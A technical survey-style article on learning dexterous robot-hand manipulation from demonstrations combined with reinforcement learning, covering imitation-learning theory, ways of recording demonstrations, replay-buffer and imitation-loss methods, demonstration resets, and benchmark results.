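The theorem assumes that the engineer knows the reward function, which is reasonable for a rule such as "within 5 cm of the target". Its other assumptions are poorly suited to a robot hand. One version requires a finite number of states, but dividing the range of each of 24 joints into ten positions already gives $10^{24}$ states. The theorem's bound contains the cube of that number.

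The other version covers continuous states, if they follow

$$x_{t+1} = A\phi(x_t) + Bu_t + \text{noise}$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the command, $\phi$ is a function that the engineer chooses in advance, and the algorithm learns the matrices $A$ and $B$. A command has the same immediate effect, $Bu_t$, in every state. When a real finger closes, it moves the ball only if it is touching it, and the force jumps at the moment of contact. A clever choice of $\phi$ might capture some of this, but the engineer would have to know the physics of the contact beforehand.

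The theorem also counts only trials on the real robot. It assumes that some algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in the model. That search is itself hard when the reward is sparse, though it can't damage the robot because it runs on a computer.

With high probability, the resulting policy does nearly as well as the teacher. It may do better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The teacher doesn't have to be good. Abbeel and Ng note that the proof needs only an initial model that is accurate for one good policy, so a few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough. Even bad demonstrations alone are enough if they pass through the right states.

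The theorem places no limit on damage, so the claim that these trials are gentler than deliberate exploration still rests on the helicopter flights. The proof depends on failed policies reaching states that the model predicts badly, and nobody knows what might break in those states.

### Why coverage replaces search

Later theory replaces the teacher with the more general idea of coverage. Recorded data cover a policy if they contain the states and actions that the policy would produce, often enough to learn from. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, use the ratio

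$$C^\star = \max_{s,a,h} \frac{d^\star_h(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}_h(s,a)}$$

where $d^\star_h$ is how often the best policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $d^{\text{data}}_h$ is how often the data show this. If the best policy always closes the fingers on the ball at a certain step but only one recording in twenty does so, the ratio is at least 20. If no recording does, it is infinite, and no method can be sure of learning the policy from the recordings alone.

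A robot that can also practise doesn't need complete coverage. Li and colleagues let the data miss a fraction $\sigma$ of the steps that the best policy takes. If the remaining steps are well covered and there is enough data overall, the practice the robot needs is about

$$\min(H\sigma,\, 1)$$

times what it would need without any recordings. $H\sigma$ is the average number of uncovered steps per episode. If the recordings miss one step in every ten episodes, the robot needs a tenth of the practice. If they miss a step in every episode, this formula gives no saving at all. The result holds only for finitely many states and actions, but it suggests that a small gap in the recordings can be expensive if every attempt has to cross it.

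*Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for a critic that generalises between states, as a critic for a hand must. Its algorithm, Hy-Q, repeatedly fits the critic to the recordings and to the robot's own attempts, and always takes the action the critic rates highest. If the critic's estimates are consistent on the recordings and on the states its own policy visits, the policy is at least as good as any policy the recordings cover. If they aren't, the policy must be visiting states unlike those in the data so far, and the new data correct the critic. This is much the same argument as Abbeel and Ng's, with a critic instead of a model.

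Song and colleagues use a three-state example to explain why recordings alone may not be enough. In a version adapted to the ball task, the demonstrator always grasps the ball from above, which always works. A grasp from the side works only if the wrist then turns the right way, and the recordings don't show which way that is. A critic can fit the recordings perfectly and still rate the side grasp as highly as the one from above, because it assigns a high value to the wrong turn. A policy trained only on recordings may then choose the side grasp and drop the ball, an error that one attempt on the robot would expose.

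Demonstrations already contain the long sequence of correct actions that random exploration would have to produce by luck, so they replace that search. The robot only has to find out where its estimates near that sequence are wrong.

Learning can also succeed when many of the recorded actions are bad. Song and colleagues tested Hy-Q on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are very rare, with 100,000 recorded steps. It learned nearly ten times as fast as a method based on a novelty bonus. When half of the recorded steps came from random play, behaviour cloning failed completely but Hy-Q still learned. Cloning copies the random actions too, while a critic can use rewards to distinguish good actions from bad ones. The game has only a few buttons, though, and finding the highest-rated action is harder when an action is a list of 30 real numbers.

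### Recording demonstrations for a hand

People commonly demonstrate a task to a robot hand by moving the robot directly, controlling it from a distance, or wearing a device that records their own finger movements.

In kinesthetic teaching, a person moves the robot directly. The great advantage is that the person feels the contact and the robot's sensors can record it. In *KineDex* (2025), the operator's hand moves the robot's hand through tasks such as squeezing toothpaste onto a toothbrush. Because the operator's hand blocks the camera, software paints it out of the images before training. *DexTac* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also records which parts of the robot hand touch the object and how the force is distributed, so that the policy can learn to keep contact in the right place.

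When a person demonstrates a task by moving the robot, the robot issues no commands, and using its measured joint positions as commands leaves out the force. Suppose a finger under position control pushes like a spring with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, and a ball needs a grip of 2 newtons. The commanded position then has to be 4 mm inside the ball's surface. The measured position is at the surface, so a policy that repeats it touches the ball without gripping it. KineDex addresses this by adding force control when the trained policy runs.

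In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance with a glove, a virtual-reality device or a camera that tracks the fingers. This records the robot's own commands, but software has to translate human finger positions into robot joint angles. A typical method chooses the joint angles $q$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert f_i(q) - \beta h_i \rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the position of the person's fingertip $i$, $f_i(q)$ is where the robot's matching fingertip would be, and $\beta$ corrects for the size of the hand. *DexUMI* (2025) reports that such methods struggle with the differences between human and robot hands, especially in how the thumb moves. If the robot's thumb can't reach the right point, the formula settles for the smallest total error. In free air that hardly matters, but in a pinch a few millimetres decide whether the hand holds the ball, crushes it or misses it.

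The operator usually can't feel what the robot touches. Khandate argues that this limits teleoperated hands to simple tasks, mostly opening and closing the hand, because current systems can't reproduce touch accurately enough. *CDF-Glove* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results with a glove, built for about $230, that uses cables to pull on the operator's fingers when the robot meets resistance. Operators succeeded four times as often with this feedback as without it. Policies trained on the glove's recordings had a 55% higher average success rate than policies trained on kinesthetic teaching, and finished in about 17 seconds instead of 32. But the feedback arrives about 200 milliseconds late, during which a finger closing at 10 cm per second travels 2 cm.

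Some systems record demonstrations much faster than others. *DexDirect* (2026) compared two teleoperation systems, TeleDex and AnyTeleop, with its own system, in which the operator guides the robot's arm by hand. Ten people tried five tasks, with the same total time for each system. They recorded 481 successful demonstrations with DexDirect, 151 with TeleDex and 28 with AnyTeleop. Nobody managed to wipe a whiteboard with AnyTeleop because they couldn't control how hard the hand pressed on it, and nobody managed to type on a keyboard because the delay made the hand press the same key repeatedly.

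With wearable devices, people can record demonstrations without the robot. *ExoStart* (2025) puts sensors on an exoskeleton, a frame worn on the hand, so that people can use their own sense of touch. The exoskeleton in *DexUMI* has the same relation between joint angles and fingertip positions as the robot hand, which removes most of the translation problem. *DexEXO* (2026) attaches a passive copy of the robot's hand, so the wrist camera records much the same view as it will on the robot. With *SEED-UMI* (2026), people recorded demonstrations three times as fast as by teleoperation, and the trained policies succeeded 70% of the time on average. However, engineers have to adapt the exoskeleton to each new robot hand, and wearing it makes long or delicate tasks awkward.

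The number of recorded demonstrations ranges from 25 for the relocation task to 100 in the OmniReset comparisons, with about 96 per task in DexDirect. The right number depends mostly on how much the starting positions vary. For the ball task, a fast recording method is probably better than one that records touch in detail, since people using DexDirect succeeded in 96% of their pick-and-place attempts.

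### How small errors grow

A cloned policy can fail even if every recording was successful. Suppose the policy puts the palm 1 mm off the demonstrated path. The next observation is slightly unfamiliar, so the next action is slightly worse. If the error grows by 10% a step, then after 50 steps it is

$$1 \text{ mm} \times 1.1^{50} \approx 117 \text{ mm}$$

By step 38, the error exceeds the radius of a ball 7 cm across. The demonstrator never strayed that far, so the recordings don't show how to get back.

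Recording more demonstrations helps only a little when errors grow from step to step. If the extra recordings halve the initial error and errors grow by 10% a step, the policy lasts only about seven more steps before it is equally far off. Whether errors grow at all matters much more. If they shrank by 10% a step, the policy could make a new 1 mm error at every step and never be more than 10 mm off.

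Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that error can grow exponentially with the number of steps even in systems that look harmless. With a finite set of actions, as in chess, a policy can learn to choose exactly the right one in most states, and in theory its total error then grows at most polynomially. With real-valued actions, a policy can get very close to the right number but almost never hits it exactly, so that bound doesn't apply.

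Their main theorem assumes that:

- the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both when nothing controls the system and when the demonstrator does
- the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, and the actions change smoothly with the state
- the learner has only the recordings and doesn't know how the system responds to actions
- the learned policy is also smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds the same random noise in every state, if it adds any

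Under these conditions there are tasks for which the error when the policy runs is at least a constant times

$$\min\left(1.05^H \varepsilon,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error that the best learner would make on the demonstrated states, and $L$ and $M$ limit how abruptly the policy can react to a change in state. For 200 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 17,000. The result applies to any way of learning from the recordings, including methods that also know the reward, as long as the robot doesn't practise.

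The proof uses two systems whose recordings look identical. In both, the demonstrator never drifts in a certain direction, so the recordings don't show how to correct such a drift. In one version of the example, if the policy reacts to the drift with strength $a$, each step multiplies the drift by $1.5 + a$ in one system and by $a - 0.875$ in the other. A reaction of $a = -1.5$ cancels the drift in the first system but multiplies it by −2.375 in the second. Even with the best compromise, $a = -0.3125$, the drift grows by 19% a step in both. Doing nothing at all would be safe in either system, but it wouldn't copy the demonstrator.

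The researchers built such a task and trained policies on it. As training went on, policies trained with ordinary cloning made smaller errors on held-out recordings but performed worse when run. In one comparison, random actions did better than every learned policy. The task was designed to be hard, so this isn't what happens on a typical robot, but it shows that a low error on held-out recordings doesn't prove that a policy works.

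In theory, copying does worse in unstable systems, where errors grow unless something corrects them. On some tasks in these systems, the error grows as $2^H$ up to a fixed limit, for every kind of policy. An error of one in a thousand reaches that limit in about ten steps. Much of the ball task is probably stable, because motors that hold a commanded position pull the arm back towards it. But Khandate describes holding an object with only the fingertips as inherently unstable, since a small disturbance can make the hand drop the object.

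### Chunks of actions and noisy recordings

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices, action chunking and exploratory data collection, can prevent errors from growing exponentially when a robot copies demonstrations.

With action chunking, the policy chooses several actions from one observation, and the robot carries them all out before the policy gets another. This helps keep errors from growing if the system is stable when left alone. As a rough illustration, suppose the policy could double an error each time it reacts to one, while the system by itself shrinks errors by 10% a step. If the policy reacts at every step, the error can grow by a factor of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 each time. If it reacts only every eighth step, the factor over those eight steps is 2 × 0.9⁸,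 or about 0.86, so the error shrinks.

Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, the error of a chunked policy is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The chunks can be fairly short, but the robot has to execute each one in full. Predicting eight actions and executing only the first doesn't help. With 100 demonstrations of a simulated robot hanging up a tool, slightly longer chunks drastically raised the success rate. Chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah because the simulated runner is unstable without constant correction.

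For a hand, this suggests using longer chunks while the arm reaches for the ball and shorter ones once the fingers hold it. At ten actions a second, a chunk of eight lasts 0.8 seconds. If the ball slips at the start of the chunk, it will hit the floor before the policy can react.

The other practice changes the recordings. While the expert performs the task, a program adds noise to the actions that the robot carries out but records the expert's intended actions. The recordings then show how the expert gets back on course. With noise of size $\sigma$, $T$ steps and a mixture of half noisy and half clean recordings, the error when the policy runs is at most a constant times

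$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2} \times \text{error on the recordings}$$

which grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially. It works for unstable systems too, because it adds information that ordinary recordings don't contain.

On HalfCheetah, policies trained to copy the noisy actions instead of the intended ones failed badly. The half of the recordings made without noise is necessary because noise pushes the expert off the normal path, so noisy recordings alone would teach a slightly different path. More noise is better, within limits. In simulation, a single round of noisy recording did about as well as methods that return to the expert repeatedly.

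But the proof assumes that the system responds smoothly, and it doesn't when fingers make and break contact. The experts in these experiments were also trained policies, which can react at every step. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. Noise in the fingers could make the hand drop the ball. A gentler way to record corrections is to start some demonstrations with the palm a centimetre or two out of place, or to have someone nudge the ball while the operator reaches for it.

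Simchowitz and colleagues also conclude that even ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the usual path and the demonstrator reliably corrects errors. Demonstrations that stray slightly and recover can therefore be more useful for training than very consistent ones.

### Checking the recordings before training

An engineer can find many of these problems before training, first by checking how well the recordings cover the ball's starting positions. The 30 by 45 cm patch where the ball can start divides into 54 squares of 5 by 5 cm. With 25 recordings from random positions, about 34 of the squares will have none. With 100, about eight will still be empty. Placing the ball once in each square takes only 54 recordings. The target's position varies as well, and nobody can record every combination, but the recordings should at least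 spread the target over its whole range. Plotting the palm's path in all the recordings also shows whether they include any corrections or just one narrow path.

Next, the engineer should return the robot and the ball to a recorded starting state and replay the recorded actions. If the hand misses the ball, the cause may be a delay between the camera and the commands, a poor translation from human to robot fingers, or a ball slightly out of position. If the fingers reach the ball but don't hold it, the recording probably lacks grip force. Ten successful replays out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, so a few replays will reveal gross errors but not occasional ones. A good recording can also fail because the operator was adjusting to a slipping ball and a replay can't adjust, so the engineer should check where each replay fails before discarding the recording.

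The engineer can also use the replays to measure forces, at reduced speed at first, because cloning copies rough handling along with everything else. The engineer should compare the highest contact force, motor current and joint speed in each recording with the limits in the robot's controller, and should run the recorded actions through the same action filter that training will use. If the filter changes many of them, the policy will learn commands that the robot never carries out as recorded.

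Discarding the bad recordings can leave new gaps on the table, so the count of empty squares needs repeating afterwards.

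## Combining demonstrations with the reward signal in training

Once the recordings pass these checks, the engineer must decide how to use them in training. Demonstrations can initialize the policy's parameters, add examples to the critic's training data, provide a second objective alongside the reward, or supply starting states for episodes. Most methods that work combine at least two of these uses.

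### Copying first, then training with reward

The simplest plan is to clone the demonstrations and then continue with reinforcement learning. Whether the copied policy survives depends largely on the algorithm.

Policy-gradient methods judge actions by returns that the robot actually collected. If a cloned policy succeeds in 1% of its attempts, a batch of 200 has an 87% chance of containing a success, and the update makes the actions in that attempt more likely. Algorithms that rely on a critic are more fragile. They move the policy's parameters $\theta$ along

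$$\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\;\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)$$

The first factor is the direction in which changing the action raises the critic's estimate, and the second converts that into a change in the policy's parameters. Cloning trains the policy but not the critic, so the critic's parameters are still random. The first factor therefore points in an arbitrary direction, and the update moves the policy's actions that way. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each gradient, so the steps are about the same size even if the random critic's slope is slight.

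Nair and colleagues cloned a block-stacking policy from demonstrations and then switched to reinforcement learning, but the first round of updates destroyed the cloned behaviour. Training the critic beforehand on stored experience didn't help, because that experience included none of the cloned policy's own attempts. They don't report testing the obvious fix, which is to freeze the policy while it practises and train only the critic.

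Even if the cloned policy's behavior survives reinforcement learning, training uses the recordings only once, to create that policy. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe this drawback in the hammer task, where the cloned policy seldom got as far as the nail. The recordings of good swings would be useful once reinforcement learning has made the pick-up reliable, but training no longer uses them at that stage.

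### Keeping the recordings in the replay buffer

An engineer can also load the demonstrations into the replay buffer before training starts and never delete them. The critic then trains on successes from the first update. *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (Vecerik, Hester and colleagues, 2017) used this method for a robot arm that inserts plugs and clips into sockets.

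The difficulty is that each successful recording contains only one step with a reward. An ordinary critic update passes that information back by a single step, so a 25-step demonstration needs at least 25 well-ordered updates before the first action gets any credit. Vecerik and colleagues sped this up by also training the critic on longer stretches of experience:

$$R_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_i + \gamma^n Q(s_n, \pi(s_n))$$

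This carries the reward back $n$ steps at once. They also drew some steps more often than others, with a probability that grows with the priority

$$p_i = \delta_i^2 + \lambda\,\lvert\nabla_a Q(s_i,a_i)\rvert^2 + \epsilon + \epsilon_D$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the critic's last error on step $i$, the second term measures how strongly that step affects the policy update, and $\epsilon$ gives every step some chance of being sampled. The bonus $\epsilon_D$ applies only to demonstrated steps.

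On four simulated insertion tasks, with 100 demonstrations each and 64 training runs per method, this method learned nearly as well from a sparse reward as from a shaped one. Cloning alone did poorly on all four. The trained policies usually finished in a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrators. A single demonstration was enough for one task, and going from 50 to 100 made little difference. The method also worked in two runs on a real arm. But these tasks all left out the hardest part of the ball task, because the team had fixed the plug or clip rigidly to the gripper.

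The same method did much worse on tasks for a full hand. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that their own method learned all four of their hand tasks before this one showed any progress. Its underlying algorithm had also failed on those tasks with a shaped reward, so the demonstration buffer may not have been the cause.

Demonstrations also make up a shrinking share of the buffer as training goes on. Suppose it starts with 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each, or 5,000 steps in all. After 500,000 steps of practice, a batch of 256 steps drawn uniformly at random contains only two or three demonstrated steps on average. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that keeps the share fixed, called reinforcement learning with prior data (RLPD). It draws half of every batch from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own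 experience. RLPD has no cloning stage and no imitation loss, so it doesn't need good demonstrations.

On complex tasks, the even split alone could make the critic's estimates grow without limit. To train the critic, the algorithm evaluates $Q(s', \pi(s'))$, often for actions that appear in no recording and the robot hasn't tried. If one of these estimates is too high by chance, the policy moves towards that action and the error enters the next round of training targets. Good demonstrations contain few bad actions, so they do little to correct these overestimates.

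Ball and colleagues limit the damage with layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the critic network to a fixed overall size before the last layer. If $\psi$ stands for these values and $w$ for the weights of the last layer, then for any action at all

$$\lvert Q(s,a)\rvert = \lvert w^\top \mathrm{relu}(\psi)\rvert \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\psi\rVert \le \lVert w\rVert$$

The estimate for an untried action can still be wrong, but it can't be vastly higher than the estimates for actions in the data. The policy can still depart from the demonstrations. RLPD also trains a large group of critics so that it can make many updates per step without overfitting. On the hardest of the benchmarks tested, it did up to 2.5 times as well as earlier methods.

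An engineer can check a critic for runaway value estimates by comparing its outputs with the range of possible values. With a reward of −1 per step until success and $\gamma = 0.98$, every true value lies between −50 and 0, so an output of +10 is wrong even if the training curves look good.

### An imitation loss that fades

A more direct way to keep using the demonstrations is to reward the policy for copying them throughout training. Rajeswaran and colleagues call their version demonstration-augmented policy gradient. It starts from a cloned policy and adds a second sum to the usual update:

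$$g = \sum_{\text{own steps}} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat A(s,a) \;+ \sum_{\text{demonstrated steps}} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; \lambda_0 \lambda_1^{k} \max \hat A$$

where $k$ counts the updates so far and $\max\hat A$ is the largest advantage in the current batch. With $\lambda_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.95$, the first update treats every demonstrated action as if it had a tenth of the advantage of the robot's best action. This weight halves about every 13 updates. The reasoning is that the demonstrator's actions are at least as good as the policy's at first, but copying them would hold back a policy that has caught up.

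The 2017 experiments used 25 demonstrations per task and the simulated 24-joint hand. The table shows how many hours of simulated robot time each method needed to reach 90% success.

| Task | Demonstrations and sparse reward | Shaped reward only | Sparse reward only | Speed-up over shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | 5.77 | 98 | never | 17× |
| Hammer | 6.1 | 50 | never | 8× |
| Door | 4.67 | 16.2 | never | 3.5× |
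| Pen | 3.33 | 96 | 322 | 29× |

Rajeswaran and colleagues write that training on relocation became almost 30 times faster, but the hours they report give a factor of 17. The speedup was 29-fold on the pen task, in which the hand turns a pen to a target angle. They also write that training took under five hours, although relocation and the hammer task took longer.

The pen demonstrations came from a policy that the team had already trained at length with a shaped reward, because people found the pen hard to turn in virtual reality without a sense of touch. The 3.33 hours exclude that training, so an engineer starting from nothing couldn't expect a 29-fold saving. Turning the pen was also the only task that the hand eventually learned from a sparse reward alone, presumably because random finger movements sometimes turn a pen to roughly the right angle.

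The demonstrations also changed how the hand moved. Policies trained with a shaped reward gripped objects in strange ways and moved erratically, and the relocation policy did badly when the ball's size or mass changed. Policies trained with demonstrations moved more like a person and handled such changes better. Smoother movement is probably gentler on hardware, but nobody measured forces, and the experiments were all in simulation.

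### Copying only where the critic agrees

Fading the loss on a schedule assumes that the engineer can guess when the policy will overtake the demonstrator. Nair and colleagues let the critic decide instead, separately for each recorded step. Their imitation loss is

$$L = \sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i\rVert^2 \;\mathbf{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big]$$

and the policy's parameters move along

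$$\lambda_1 \nabla_\theta J - \lambda_2 \nabla_\theta L$$

where $J$ is the expected return according to the critic. The bracket equals 1 if the critic rates the demonstrated action above the policy's own action, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a demonstrator hesitated with the gripper half closed. If the critic puts the value of waiting at −30 and the value of the policy's own action, closing the gripper, at −29, the loss ignores that step and the policy doesn't learn to hesitate. An untrained critic keeps or drops steps more or less at random, so the policy still copies a good share of them early on.

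Nair and colleagues tested this in 2017 on a simulated arm that had to build a tower of up to six blocks. The arm was far easier to control than a hand because it had a simple gripper and each action was only four numbers. They kept 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality and discarded more than half of their recordings because the operator had knocked the tower over. All their reinforcement learning methods also used hindsight relabelling. The table gives success rates in percent. With the "per block" reward, the robot earns more for each block in place.

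| Blocks and reward | Filtered imitation loss | The same, plus resets | Cloning only | No demonstrations | Cloning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, goal only | 99 | 97 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| 3, goal only | 99 | 89 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, goal only | 1 | 54 | – | – | – |
| 4, per block | 91 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, per block | 49 | 50 | – | – | – |
| 6, per block | 4 | 32 | – | – | – |

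Each figure is the highest success rate a typical run reached at any time. In the last column, cloning followed by reinforcement learning scores the same as cloning alone because its success rate peaked before the updates ruined the policy.

The evidence is weaker in the lower rows of the table. Nair and colleagues ran each method five times on three blocks, twice on four and five blocks, and once on six. The rise from 4% to 32% on the tallest tower therefore comes from a single run of each method.

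They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without hindsight relabelling, the arm never stacked three blocks. Without the filter, it learned more slowly on three blocks, and results on taller towers were mixed. Removing the imitation loss but keeping the demonstrations in the buffer halved the speed of learning on three blocks. With four blocks, the arm never completed the tower and stopped after adding one block.

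Stopping there is a sensible response to the reward. Suppose four blocks of a six-block tower are in place, and trying to add the fifth succeeds with probability $q$. Success earns one more point per step, while knocking the tower down to its first block loses three. The attempt pays only if

$$q > 3(1-q), \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > 0.75$$

A policy that can't yet place blocks reliably earns more reward by waiting than by trying, but it never improves if it waits. The imitation loss keeps pushing it to keep placing blocks, because the demonstrators always did.

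### Starting episodes inside a demonstration

The runs in the "resets" column also used the recordings as starting points. In some training episodes, the simulator restored a random moment from a random demonstration, and the policy continued from there. When most of a tower was already built, the arm often earned the higher rewards that it would otherwise have avoided trying for, because trying put its tower at risk.

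Resets to demonstration states helped with the tallest tower but reduced success with two and three blocks. Nair and colleagues explain that resets shift practice towards late states and make the critic's value estimates too high, which only hurts a policy that was already learning. The results for four blocks support this. With a goal-only reward, the arm almost never succeeded without resets, and adding them raised the success rate from 1% to 54%. With the per-block reward, which the arm could already learn from, resets lowered it from 91% to 73%. Whether resets help seems to depend less on the tower's height than on whether the policy can find reward without them.

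Choosing moments evenly from the whole recording is also wasteful. Early in training, most of them are too far from the goal for the policy to succeed. Tao, Shukla and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demo Efficiency*, start at the end and work backwards, keeping a separate starting point for each demonstration:

1. Set the starting point to the last step, where the task is already complete.
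2. For each episode, pick a demonstration, favouring those with the most left to learn, and start at its starting point or slightly later.
3. When the last few episodes from a starting point have all succeeded, move it back a few steps.
4. When every starting point has reached the beginning, switch to the task's full range of starting states. Practise most on the states from which the policy sometimes succeeds.

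On a set of simulated gripper tasks, with five demonstrations each, the policy took about 241,000 steps to succeed from the start of every demonstration. It took about 415,000 when the starting points in all demonstrations moved back together, and with evenly chosen starting points it still hadn't succeeded after a million. The full method then succeeded 70.5% of the time after two million steps, while RLPD never succeeded. The gap was much smaller on hand tasks from the same family as the ball task, where the full method averaged 62.3 out of 100 after a million steps and RLPD averaged 56.4.

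Bauza, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DemoStart*, brought this idea to a real hand with three fingers and 12 joints on a seven-joint arm. Their rule for choosing starting states follows from the fact that a batch of identical outcomes teaches nothing. Before practising from a state, the policy tries it four times, and the state qualifies only if some tries succeed and some fail. If the true chance of success is $p$, the probability of a mixed result is

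$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

which is 88% for $p = 0.5$, 34% for $p = 0.1$ and 4% for $p = 0.01$. The program tries an ordinary starting state first, then up to eight moments from one demonstration, from the earliest to the latest. It practises 50 times from the first state that qualifies. As the policy improves, earlier moments begin to qualify, so the starting point moves back without any schedule.

The table shows success rates at inserting a plug in simulation, with 20 demonstrations and a sparse reward.

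| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0% |
| Plus starts from demonstrations, chosen evenly | 0% |
| Plus the mixed-result rule | 97.2% |
| Plus the preference for early moments | 99.6% |

DemoStart uses the states in the recordings but not the actions. The demonstrators could therefore use a simple six-way joystick instead of controlling every finger, and some of them turned the plug upright without inserting it. They could also be slow. To put a screwdriver in a cup, the demonstrators took a median of 93 seconds and the policy took a median of 3.5.

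To move to the real robot, the team trained a second policy to copy the first one from camera images. This second policy lifted the plug in 97% of attempts, turned a cube to the right side in 97% and inserted the plug in 64%. A policy cloned from more than 2,000 demonstrations on the real robot lifted the plug in 64% and inserted it in 2%. Insertion attempts could last three minutes on the real robot, compared with ten seconds in simulation, and the robot often needed many tries. The method uses a lot of computing because the mixed-result rule discards most of the simulated episodes.

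In 2025, *ExoStart* combined this training method with demonstrations from its wearable exoskeleton. The exoskeleton records joint angles and camera-tracked object positions, which are too noisy to load directly into a simulator. A planning program therefore searches for three hours per demonstration to find simulated movements that follow the recording and obey the simulator's physics. The program turned 9 to 15 demonstrations of each task into 25 to 150 usable ones. The last column of the table shows results from 50 attempts per task on the real hand.

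| Task | Demonstrations | Success in simulation | Success on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing a box upright | 11 | 97% | 94% |
| Flipping a cube | 9 | 95% | 62% |
| Turning a key in a lock | 13 | 99% | 56% |
| Opening an earphone case | 13 | 99% | 56% |
| Inserting a peg | 10 | 99% | 54% |
| Unscrewing a nut | 13 | 89% | 50% |
| Installing a light bulb | 15 | 98% | 2% |

Results in simulation are similar across these tasks, while the real ones range from 2% to 94%. In the simulator, the light bulb could pass through the thin wall of its socket, and the policy had learned to push it through. When the key task had one demonstration instead of 13, success in simulation stayed at 99%, but successes on the real hand fell from 28 to 17 in 50 attempts. Extra demonstrations can therefore be worth recording even when they don't improve results in simulation.

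Because training ignores the demonstrated actions, the policy can drift from the demonstrated movement. Some policies moved their joints very fast or took shortcuts, and one unscrewed the nut with two fingers where the operator had used three. The team added rules that ended an episode when this happened, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. This is a serious drawback for a hand near people or fragile objects, since a major reason to record a person is to get movements that a person would consider safe.

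### Why hardware rarely allows such starts

A simulator can restore a moment from the middle of a demonstration by setting every position and speed. On a real robot, the motors can return the joints to their recorded angles, but they can't put a ball back in mid-air between the fingers. A person could hold it there, but not with the recorded speed or grip force. Tao and colleagues accept that, for this reason, their method generally has to run in simulation.

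Even a simulator may not restore contact exactly. When Ping and colleagues replayed the recorded actions of successful demonstrations from their recorded starting states in the DexArena benchmark, which they developed, only 78% succeeded again, because tiny differences in the contact forces grew during the replay. The success rate was 98% for opening and closing things, but only 65% for insertion and assembly.

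Partial resets are possible on hardware when the object can't move by itself. If the plug is part of the gripper, as in the insertion experiments of Vecerik and colleagues, the arm can return to any recorded position. In the ball task, the robot can start with its open palm next to the ball, so it skips the reaching stage but must still learn the grasp.

### Turning a demonstration into a reward

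Some methods use the demonstration to compute the reward. At each step, the reward is higher the closer the robot's hand and the object are to their positions in the recording. *One Demonstration, Many Objects* (2026) calls this approach motion tracking and describes it as widespread in computer animation and in training humanoid robots to walk. Motion tracking doesn't require a record of the robot's own actions, so a recording of a human hand can serve as the reference. But the reward is no longer sparse, and it can discourage contact, as in the earlier case of a policy that learned not to touch the object.

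Recent work gives contact a larger role. NVIDIA's *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* (2026) guides the policy with both human movement and the forces and torques that contact can apply to the object. It includes 4,739 simulated two-handed tasks. *EaDex* reduces the demonstration's influence according to the policy's reward for contact, rather than on a fixed schedule, so a hand that hasn't yet learned to touch the object properly keeps its guidance for longer.

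### How the combination compares with imitation today

The most useful recent comparison comes from DexArena, which Ping and colleagues published in 2026. They trained six methods on 30 short simulated tasks for a 22-joint hand on an arm, with 100 demonstrations per task:

- PPO, starting from a cloned policy, with an imitation loss and starting states that move back through the demonstrations
- RLPD
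- ACT, which imitates by predicting chunks of 25 actions
- Diffusion Policy, which imitates by turning random numbers into a sequence of actions in many small steps
- GR00T and π0.5, large models that other teams had already trained on robot data, and that Ping and colleagues trained further on the demonstrations

Splitting the tasks by how long the demonstrators typically took shows a pattern that isn't visible in the overall averages. All figures are success rates in percent. The last column is for the same 30 tasks in kitchens the policies hadn't seen.

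| Method | All 30 tasks | 18 tasks under 10 seconds | 12 tasks over 10 seconds | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with demonstrations | 27.9 | 46 | 0 | 21.7 |
| RLPD | 54.3 | 84 | 10 | 17.8 |
| ACT | 58.0 | 68 | 44 | 45.4 |
| Diffusion Policy | 39.2 | 57 | 13 | 17.2 |
| π0.5 | 52.1 | 66 | 31 | 49.2 |
| GR00T | 61.4 | 77 | 38 | 41.7 |

On the shorter tasks, RLPD was the best of the six. It pressed a blender's button every time, compared with 66% for ACT, and put the lid on the blender in 78% of attempts, compared with 26%. On the longer tasks it nearly always failed. It never moved an apple from the fridge to the blender, which ACT did 92% of the time. This fits the theory that practice can improve a behaviour once the robot succeeds now and then. On a long task the robot may still never succeed, and then the reward adds no information to the recordings.

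The comparison is too uneven to settle which approach is better. RLPD trained for at most 500,000 steps, about seven hours of robot time, and stopped early if it kept scoring zero, so some of its failures might have become successes with more training. On the other hand, the scores for RLPD and PPO come from their best point in training, while those for GR00T come from the end.

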